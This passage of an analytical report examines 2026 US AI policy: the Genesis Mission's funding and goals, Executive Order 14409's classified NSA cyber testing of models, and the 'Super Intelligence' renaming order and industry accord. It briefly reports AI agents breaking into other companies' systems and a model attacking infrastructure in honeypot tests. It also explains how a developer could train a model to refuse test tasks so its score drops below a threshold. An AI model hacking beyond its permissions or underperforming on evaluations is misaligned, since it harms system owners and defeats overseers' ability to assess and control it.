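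| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely |
| July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026, then yearly | Report to the president, including on measurable scientific advances |

The Department of Energy announced 26 challenges in February. In slides from March (Department of Energy, 2026), it named existing computing centers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and other national laboratories as the platform's first infrastructure.

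The 270-day task was the most important, but Trump's order only required the department to "seek to" demonstrate an initial capability, if it had the money. The department did so on July 22, a month early, by playing a pre-recorded video at a Washington summit after several delays. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that some of the audience felt slightly let down. In the video, a researcher could pick a commercial AI model and start work without waiting for a purchase order. The platform would also offer simulation agents and laboratory datasets. An Oak Ridge official said the team had spent months making it possible for people from different institutions to use a single login.

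A shared login is useful because scientists lose a lot of time to paperwork and passwords, but it is weak evidence that AI speeds up discovery. FedScoop's account includes no results on any of the challenges, although the order called for a demonstration on at least one.

The department also selected 278 research projects that day. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection does not commit the department to funding a project, according to the same announcement. Most of the projects belong to small teams, which get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months under the terms reported in FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. Their final results are therefore unlikely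 before spring 2027.

*DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that two weeks before the deadline, the department asked outsiders to help with Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight science model it is developing with the company Arcee. By August 21, the department had announced the model but not released it. The mission had also lost Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic was among its first industry partners, but by March it was no longer on the mission's website, after its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials who put scientific progress first would have been reluctant to give up a leading developer's models over a military contract.

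By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 projects and a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) opens with these figures, along with the number of institutions and the value of partners' contributions. The figures measure how much the department has started, not research productivity. Gil and the laboratory directors declined to name a single result that would count as success.

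### The money and the cuts

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | Over $320 million | Awarded, largely to national laboratories |
| Call for research teams, March 2026 | $293 million | $250 million allocated by July |
| Federal agencies' commitments, July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Pledged |
| Industry contributions | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and similar help |
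| Twelve larger projects, October 2026 | $159 million | Announced |
| Request for AI supercomputers, fiscal year 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Senate draft for the mission, fiscal year 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Not yet law in late November |

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the first awards included $30 million for Argonne. The October figure comes from *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). The largest sum, the more than $5 billion in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), is the hardest to interpret, because the commitments came from more than 15 agencies and an agency can put a new label on research it would have funded anyway.

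Officials have said that the money is not enough. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* quotes the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, as saying in April, "We need a lot more." In November, Gil said that funding was limiting the mission's impact and that preparing old datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both men were asking Congress for money, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but the rejected request shows that it is real.

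Critics mostly object to the cuts the administration proposed at the same time. For 2027 it asked Congress for $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science, which had received about $8.8 billion in each of the two previous years. The proposed one-year cut of $4.8 billion is nearly as large as everything agencies had pledged to the Genesis Mission. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, welcomed the awards but told Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, that he worried about the NSF. He expected some future advances in AI to come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Navin Girishankar of CSIS said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that American leadership in science was hard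 to reconcile with four decades of falling public spending on research.

The administration also proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion. Within that office, Basic Energy Sciences would lose 20%, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). That program pays for the country's main neutron sources, the kind of instrument AXIS needs to test its molecules. The budget would therefore have funded more machines for generating ideas while cutting funds for the facilities used to test them.

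Supporters answer that AI lets scientists get more from limited budgets. Norbert Holtkamp, Fermilab's director, said that laboratories could "do more with less" only by sharing resources, and that "we have to use these tools". Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The proposed cuts are weak evidence that officials expect AI to replace some ordinary research, because Trump had also tried to cut the NSF in his first term, before large language models were widely known.

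### What doubling in ten years requires

To double in ten years, research productivity has to grow by

2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 7.2% a year.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured the historical trend in research productivity, which it defined as the annual growth rate that research produces divided by the number of researchers, adjusted for their wages. Across the US economy, research productivity had fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s, halving every 13 years. Chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as they had needed in the early 1970s.

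The department did not say whether it means to double today's productivity or the level the country would otherwise have reached. If the old trend continued, productivity would fall by about 40% in ten years. Doubling today's level would then require AI to make researchers 3.3 times as productive as they would have been without it, a gain of about 13% a year. Doubling the level they would otherwise have reached would require a gain of only 7.2% a year, but productivity would end up just 20% higher than it is now.

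Bloom and his colleagues measured economic growth, but the department could count discoveries, patents or prototypes per dollar, and might then report a doubling that their measure would not show. The department should choose its measure soon, because officials who choose in 2035 could pick whichever one happens to have doubled.

### Evidence on AI in science

The largest study of the question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in Nature. It used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6%, and they engaged with one another's work 22% less.

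This comparison probably exaggerates how much AI helped individual scientists, because ambitious, well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it. Much of the data also predates chatbots. The narrowing is a particular concern for the Genesis Mission because AI works best in fields with plenty of data, and Trump built the mission around existing federal datasets. The mission could therefore draw researchers toward questions that already have good data and away from new questions.

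In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and could use AI only on a randomly chosen subset. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterward they believed it had made them 20% faster. Programming is only a part of science, and AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply. But the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still a good reason not to judge the mission by asking scientists whether they feel more productive.

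The most encouraging example is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's biological target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported a trial with 71 patients in Nature Medicine. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. Human testing began in late 2021 and had already taken twice as long as designing the drug, with larger trials still to come.

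### The steps that remain slow

AI is fastest at work that scientists can do on a computer, such as reading papers, writing code, and proposing and simulating designs. GridFM 2.0, one of the mission's projects, is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios a day. Utilities will still need permits, transformers and years of construction to build the recommended grid.

As an invented example, suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop: two years of design, two of laboratory and animal tests, and six of human trials. If AI makes the design stage ten times faster, the total is

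0.2 + 2 + 6 = 8.2 years.

The whole project is only 18% shorter, and even instant design would shorten it by only 20%. This limit is the best argument for the robotic laboratories in Trump's order, though robots can't reduce the time it takes for a patient's disease to progress.

AI could still double productivity by choosing better experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need half as many trials for each new drug, even if every trial took as long as before. One promising drug is not enough to show that AI is raising the success rate.

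These delays make it harder to infer from the target what officials believe about AGI. Doubling in ten years is a modest target for anyone who expects machines to match human scientists by 2029, since a laboratory could then run thousands of them at once. Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor" and has complained that people focus too much on the AI and forget that it is "for science, for engineering". He seems to expect a powerful new scientific instrument. But even an official who expected AGI might choose a cautious target, because clinical trials and power plants would still take years.

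## The classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, six months after launching the Genesis Mission, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, largely because of a single model that Anthropic had built. In the order, he told security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and he invited developers to show the government their most capable models before anyone else saw them.

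### Mythos and the drafting of the order

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed that AI could far outpace people at finding and exploiting new software flaws, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Less than two years earlier, NTIA had thought that, in the near term, AI might help attackers most with phishing. The UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities in April, so American officials did not have to rely only on Anthropic's account.

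The speed at which AI finds flaws matters because someone has to fix each one. If a model finds 100 flaws a week and a software company can fix only 20, the backlog grows by 80 a week, and an attacker with a similar model can find the same unfixed flaws. In the order, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate software scanning, confirm reported flaws and decide which to patch first. This suggests that officials expected AI to find far more than a few flaws a year.

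eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the administration debated for months how to handle the technology. An earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to Federal News Network. The final order gives it at most 30. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* also mentions internal disagreements over timing.

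Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. If a developer already spends four weeks on its own final tests, a 30-day government review can run at the same time and delay release by only about two days, while a 90-day review would delay it by about two months. Sacks added that government lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days, because "every day counts" in the AI race. His argument depends on two months being a long time in AI, so it is fair evidence that he expected fast progress, although as a venture capitalist he also had other reasons to dislike delays.

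Sacks also wrote that the framework was meant "only" for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not for minor updates. The order contains no such limit. If the threshold is a fixed score, minor updates to a model that already exceeds it will exceed it too. The order would match Sacks's description only if the NSA raised the threshold over time or compared each model with its predecessors.

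### Section 3, step by step

The text in the Federal Register sets out a process with five parts.

1. By August 1, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director decides the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and others.
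3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may together choose which partners get the model early.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which can come before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to some banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, the government's access can begin on August 2. The banks then have a month to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers can use the same model. Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

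The NSA director's role is somewhat unclear because the order, read literally, has the director determine the threshold but does not separately assign the decision about whether each model meets it. Lawyers have assumed that the director does both. Arnold & Porter (2026) wrote that the NSA has the final say over which models meet the threshold, and Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that an intelligence agency decides instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Under section 3, NIST is only consulted, through the Commerce Department.

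Breaking Defense pointed out that a developer can refuse to share a model but not to be assessed. The NSA may test any model it can get, and it has to share its results with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, said the label "isn't voluntary at all". But the NSA needs a company's help to test a model before release, because it has no other lawful way to get one. Once the model is on sale, the NSA can test it like any other customer.

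Trump ended section 3 with a clause that bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause gave up very little power. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to create a licensing system lawfully, either an existing one, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The clause also applies only to section 3, so officials can still use export controls or other laws against a model.

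### Compared with Biden's threshold

| Question | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What do officials measure? | Arithmetic operations used in training | Performance on hacking tests |
| Who measures it? | The developer, which reports to the Commerce Department | The NSA |
| Is the threshold public? | Yes, 10^26 operations | No |
| Must companies comply? | Yes, by sending reports | No |

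Trump's arrangement is voluntary, but it could be a heavier burden than Biden's mandatory requirement if a company feels unable to refuse. Under Biden, a company mainly had to provide information, whereas a company that takes part in Trump's arrangement hands over the model itself, possibly for a month.

In NSM-25, Biden had already ordered the NSA to conduct classified testing. Trump's main addition was to use high scores to determine which models the government asks to see first.

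### What a secret hacking test does better

Testing a model's hacking ability directly avoids the main weakness of counting operations, because a model that is good at hacking will do well on the NSA's tests even if its developer used little compute. The testers also would not spend time on a huge model that is poor at hacking.

Secrecy makes the test harder to cheat. Suppose a model is covered if it solves at least 60 of 100 tasks. A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could take a model that solves 65 and train it to refuse six of them, lowering its score to 59. Hickok (2026), who is otherwise critical of the order, adds in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a public test would let adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

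But this protection weakens as companies submit more models. If the NSA labeled a company's model that scored 60 on the company's own hacking test, but not its models that scored 40 and 50, the company would have a good idea of where the threshold was. A company that submits a model every few months learns this quickly, while a start-up with one model learns almost nothing. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole framework, which large companies have seen and most open-source developers have not.

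Direct testing also gives less warning. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required companies to report large training runs planned for the next six months, whereas the NSA can test a model only once a testable version exists. Results depend on the tools the testers give the model, so a model that falls just short of the threshold in August could pass it in December if someone writes better software for running it.

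### What the test misses

Only a small group can check the NSA's work. Hickok notes that Trump required no unclassified summary for Congress, gave the Government Accountability Office no role, and left the public unable to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Even the engineers who built a model might not learn its result if they lack security clearances.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so no independent expert would catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and Pentagon contracts and don't depend on money from AI developers. The NSA and its partner agencies would still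 make the final decision. Involving the centers would take extra time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but they could check the tests before any model arrived. The article also recommends that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners", since early access to a leading model is valuable and no public rule determines who gets it.

The NSA's spying on foreign networks is another reason for outside checks, because the agency must assess the danger of a model that is good at hacking but might also want to use it. Trump required protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, including limits on use, but outsiders cannot see those limits.

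The test also covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a known pathogen, although such a model would have fit Biden's 2023 definition. Biden's instructions to test for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers lapsed by the end of that week, when Trump replaced NSM-25.

A capability test may also rank models differently from a test of their behavior. GPT-6 Astra was much better at writing exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would rank as more dangerous on a hacking benchmark. But in OpenAI's honeypot tests, only Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure. To learn which model was more likely to break into something without being asked, a government would also need honeypot tests.

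### From June to August

The administration started restricting models before the framework existed. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which was already in public use. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that this contradicted the voluntary approach Trump had just announced. On June 26, OpenAI said it was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of government-vetted organizations. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

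OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not believe that such a process should become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026). RANE, a risk consultancy, thought the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the two cases as proof that the order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system. The cases do show that the administration was willing to control releases, but the tool it used against Anthropic did not come from the order and would have been available without it.

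A White House official said the agencies had met the August 1 deadline but would not describe the result (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is not, but the White House has kept it private (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials have a good security reason to hide the test questions, but it is harder to see one for hiding an unclassified document about how companies take part.

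Accounts differ on how much the companies knew. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those three and Meta had not seen the details by August 4, when officials were due to brief them. Both could be right if officials changed the draft after the companies reviewed it. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror reviews already under way.

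At the August 4 meeting, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Companies that had not been at the meeting had to decide whether to join a program whose terms they could not read.

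The White House also told leading developers in August that it would exempt models with publicly available weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The exemption has some logic, since giving trusted partners a head start makes less sense when the developer plans to release the model to everyone. But early testing matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them after release.

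### Reviews since August

Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on August 27 that the agency wanted "access to all the models", a much wider aim than access to the step-changes Sacks had described. The NSA wants this partly because it wants to use the models as well as test them. Kosiba confirmed talks with developers but named none (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), and he did not say whether any company had yet shared an unreleased model.

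GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public case of a review under the framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had examined the model before release. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, he said the process was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". Astra very probably counts as a covered frontier model, because OpenAI found that it had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, but neither Altman nor the government is reported to have called it one. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that the public still did not know which models the framework covers.

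The reviews have also affected Britain's testers. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on September 22. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the national cyber director's office had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had finished testing them. A senior US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The institute did test Astra before its release, which is consistent with a rule that the United States goes first. No organization outside the United States, including the institute, got early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If American testing takes up most of the time before a release, the institute may not have enough time to test a model properly. That would remove one of the few independent checks on the NSA's results. British tests were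 among the early public evidence about Mythos.

Groups that usually disagree about regulation have made similar complaints. In September, a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the program voluntary "in name only". *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a future administration could punish a company for a model it considered too "woke". It also reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

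Michael's remark is the best evidence that developers cannot safely refuse. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $100 million, and an export ban would cost it $2 billion. Taking part is cheaper if the company thinks refusing would raise the chance of a ban by more than 5 percentage points. After what happened to Fable 5, an executive could easily think so. The law doesn't require a license, but a company would decide much as if it did.

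### Continuity and reversal

Trump presented the order as a continuation of his earlier policy. In its first section, he said America leads in AI because he refused to burden the industry with regulation and removed Biden's constraints. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's aim as keeping the United States "the global leader in AI innovation".

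He had a reasonable case on the narrow subject of testing. The 2025 AI Action Plan had predicted that powerful models might soon help with cyberattacks, and it had called for voluntary tests. Mythos fulfilled that prediction within a year. The continuity also predates the plan. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security* compares the framework with the promises Biden obtained from developers in 2023 that they would test models before release. Arnold & Porter's claim that the government was entering the development process "for the first time" therefore overstates the change, since AISI had also arranged to test unreleased models with developers' consent.

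The larger change was the administration's greater willingness to intervene. Sixteen months after Vance played down AI safety in Paris, officials were deciding which customers could use OpenAI's newest model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a light-touch policy that had turned into case-by-case intervention without clear rules. In September, the administration partly returned to its earlier tone by agreeing to a self-policing accord with six companies, but it kept the NSA's tests.

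The restriction on GPT-5.6 is better evidence of what officials believed than the withdrawal of Fable 5. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so it might have acted against that company even if it thought the danger was modest. It had no such dispute with OpenAI, and holding back a leading American model conflicted with its aim of getting the world to use American AI. Officials probably restricted GPT-5.6 because they believed it could do serious damage if misused.

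That belief concerned hacking and doesn't require any view about AGI, which the order does not mention. Sacks could therefore support a review of models like Mythos in 2026 without withdrawing his 2025 claim that AGI was overhyped. The order is strong evidence that the administration took AI's existing hacking ability seriously, but only slight evidence that it expected AI to match people at everything else.

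## The order to call AI "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, less than four months after ordering classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. He told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The Federal Register published the order on October 2 (91 FR 63129).

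The instruction covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to edit old regulations or contracts, and they cannot rename anything in a statute. Trump also wrote that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", but he did not explain what that means for people who write to the government. Arnold & Porter advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, but says they may want to keep the old term when they cite a law or contract that uses it.

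### Three meanings of one term

Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, a sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Trump kept the broad statutory definition of artificial intelligence, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), for the federal term. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the order therefore doesn't change which technologies federal law covers.

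Under the order, a program that a statistics student could write in an afternoon can count as Super Intelligence. For example, a federal clinic might use a program that learns from past records which patients are likely to miss appointments. In those records, patients who missed two of their last ten visits fail to come 30% of the time, so the program recommends double-booking their slots. It qualifies because people chose its objective, it makes a prediction and a recommendation, and the clinic's schedule changes as a result.

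Trump seemed to mean something narrower in the order's opening section, where he wrote that "today's frontier systems" do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

| Meaning | What a system has to do | The clinic's program | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Greatly outperform people in virtually every field | Does not qualify | Nobody has shown that it qualifies |
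| Opening section of the order | Be a frontier system that does more than automate separate mental tasks | Does not qualify | Qualifies |
| Legal definition in the order | Make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set | Qualifies | Qualifies |

The legal definition also depends on people setting the objectives, so a machine far beyond human ability that pursued its own goals would arguably fit the definition less well than the clinic's program does.

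A week before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a technical term, so the drafters had time to notice the conflict. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same objection.

### Is the name a claim about capability?

Trump's explanation was mostly about the word "artificial". "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful," he said on the morning of the signing, according to MeriTalk. He had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word makes the technology "sound fake", and he compared it to "fake news" when he spoke to reporters (Business Today). He was taking "artificial" to mean false, but the scientists who named the field meant made by people, as in "artificial light". His objection would apply equally to weak and strong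 AI systems.

The White House fact sheet comes closer to a claim about ability, saying that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". In the order, Trump also wrote that these technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "Artificial Intelligence" was first used.

That last claim is wrong about what the founders wanted. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They badly underestimated the difficulty, but their goals were at least as ambitious as anything Trump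 described.

According to the order, frontier systems "amplify human ingenuity" and "unlock new forms of creativity". Those phrases describe very good tools, and someone who expected machines to outperform people at nearly everything would probably have chosen other words. Trump also wrote that AI's capabilities are "rapidly advancing" and that they "increasingly represent" a new era, so the order contains a mild claim that AI is becoming more general and improving quickly. He gave no date or benchmark and did not claim that any system exceeds human ability.

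The name change is almost no evidence of whether the government expects AGI soon. It takes agencies some staff time, but it takes no money from other programs and commits nobody to a result. A government that expected AGI within four years would be about as likely to make the change as one that did not, so an observer who saw a 30% chance that the government expected this should stay at about 30%. A government worried about superintelligence in the technical sense might even want to keep a separate word for it. Because "super intelligence" now also covers appointment software, an intelligence analyst needs a longer phrase to warn that a foreign laboratory is close to building a superintelligence in the technical sense.

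Trump polled his social media followers on the name, announced it at the United Nations on September 22, and signed the order a week later. These origins don't suggest that specialists were trying to describe the technology more accurately. Lawyers probably contributed the definition, which keeps the order from changing the meaning of any law. The science office may also have helped with the text, since it has to pay for the order's publication and propose a better definition. Other officials were slower to adopt the term. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, still said "AI" when he briefed reporters that day, according to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. The menu on the White House's fact sheet page still listed "Lead the World in AI" as a top priority.

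### Jobs, electricity prices and the election

Another explanation in press reports was that Trump wanted to improve AI's reputation. The Hindustan Times tied the name to a backlash over electricity prices and lost jobs. It cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Trump signed the order five weeks before the midterm elections.

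The worry affected votes. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 measures on data centers were on local ballots that November and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

The word "super" fits this explanation poorly, because it is unlikely to reassure a worker who fears that a machine will take her job. Trump may simply have wanted a more impressive name for an industry he was promoting. White House spokesperson Liz Huston gave a similar reason in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), saying that the government should use a name that reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities". The fact sheet, in a Russian translation published by the Azerbaijani news site 1news, adds that the name will keep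 agencies focused on expanding the technology's capabilities and uses.

Trump also has a habit of renaming things. Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* lists the Gulf of America, Mount McKinley and, since August 2026, Lake America (Lake Ontario), which he renamed during a trade dispute. He renamed these places although they had not changed, so his renaming of AI need not reflect a forecast about machine intelligence. Promotion is the better explanation, although no official has said that the polls prompted the order.

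### Trump on AI's power and its dangers

In the same weeks, on September 29, Trump called AI "the biggest thing there is — maybe the biggest thing there's ever been". He has also said that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, according to Mediafax's *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale*. Taken literally, that is closer to the US-China Commission's fear that China would reach AGI first than to Krishnan's aim of selling American chips and models to most of the world. But Trump may not have meant it literally, because he was defending data centers against what he called a sinister conspiracy, and politicians often say that everything depends on the race they are discussing.

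Several leaders of the AI industry had called for slower progress by then, but Trump opposed slowing down. Axios reported in mid-September that he had rejected guardrails and written that the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that he vowed at the United Nations to encourage the technology instead of reining it in. Four days later, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

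Trump makes huge claims about AI but shows little concern about it. This fits a belief that AI will be an enormous industry better than a belief that machines will soon surpass people, because anyone who expected that would have to consider whether people could still control the machines.

Kratsios was calmer when he spoke to the UN Security Council on September 23. According to Wiley Rein, he emphasized economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. He also described American work on testing models and coordinating cybersecurity, so he treated some of the dangers as the government's responsibility.

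Officials treated AI accidents as possible when they dealt with China. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, they announced on September 25 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Neither government would have much use for an incident channel unless it thought an AI failure could cause trouble between them. The channel is therefore better evidence of concern than the renaming, though a serious incident could happen without AGI, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

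### The accord with six companies

A few hours before signing the order, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch. Six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

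The signatories committed their companies to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. A team inside the company that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

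Under the first layer, companies must ensure that their models do "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Biden's 2023 definition had included models that evade human control, but Trump's AI Action Plan and NSPM-11 contained little about that danger. Trump signed the accord, which does address the danger, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems.

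Signing it carried little risk for him. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it directly, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company could claim to have met the third commitment whether its auditor spent three months attacking its models or three days reading its policies. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may make audits more consistent.

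Arnold & Porter says the accord could still have legal consequences. A company that breaks a public promise may face a claim for deceptive practices and, if it is listed, may have misled its investors. The text also leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. Still, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the White House's message that day as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Vance told reporters that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

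Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He named no members and did not explain what it would do.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Clayton leads it with three other officials:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
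- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief
- Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office

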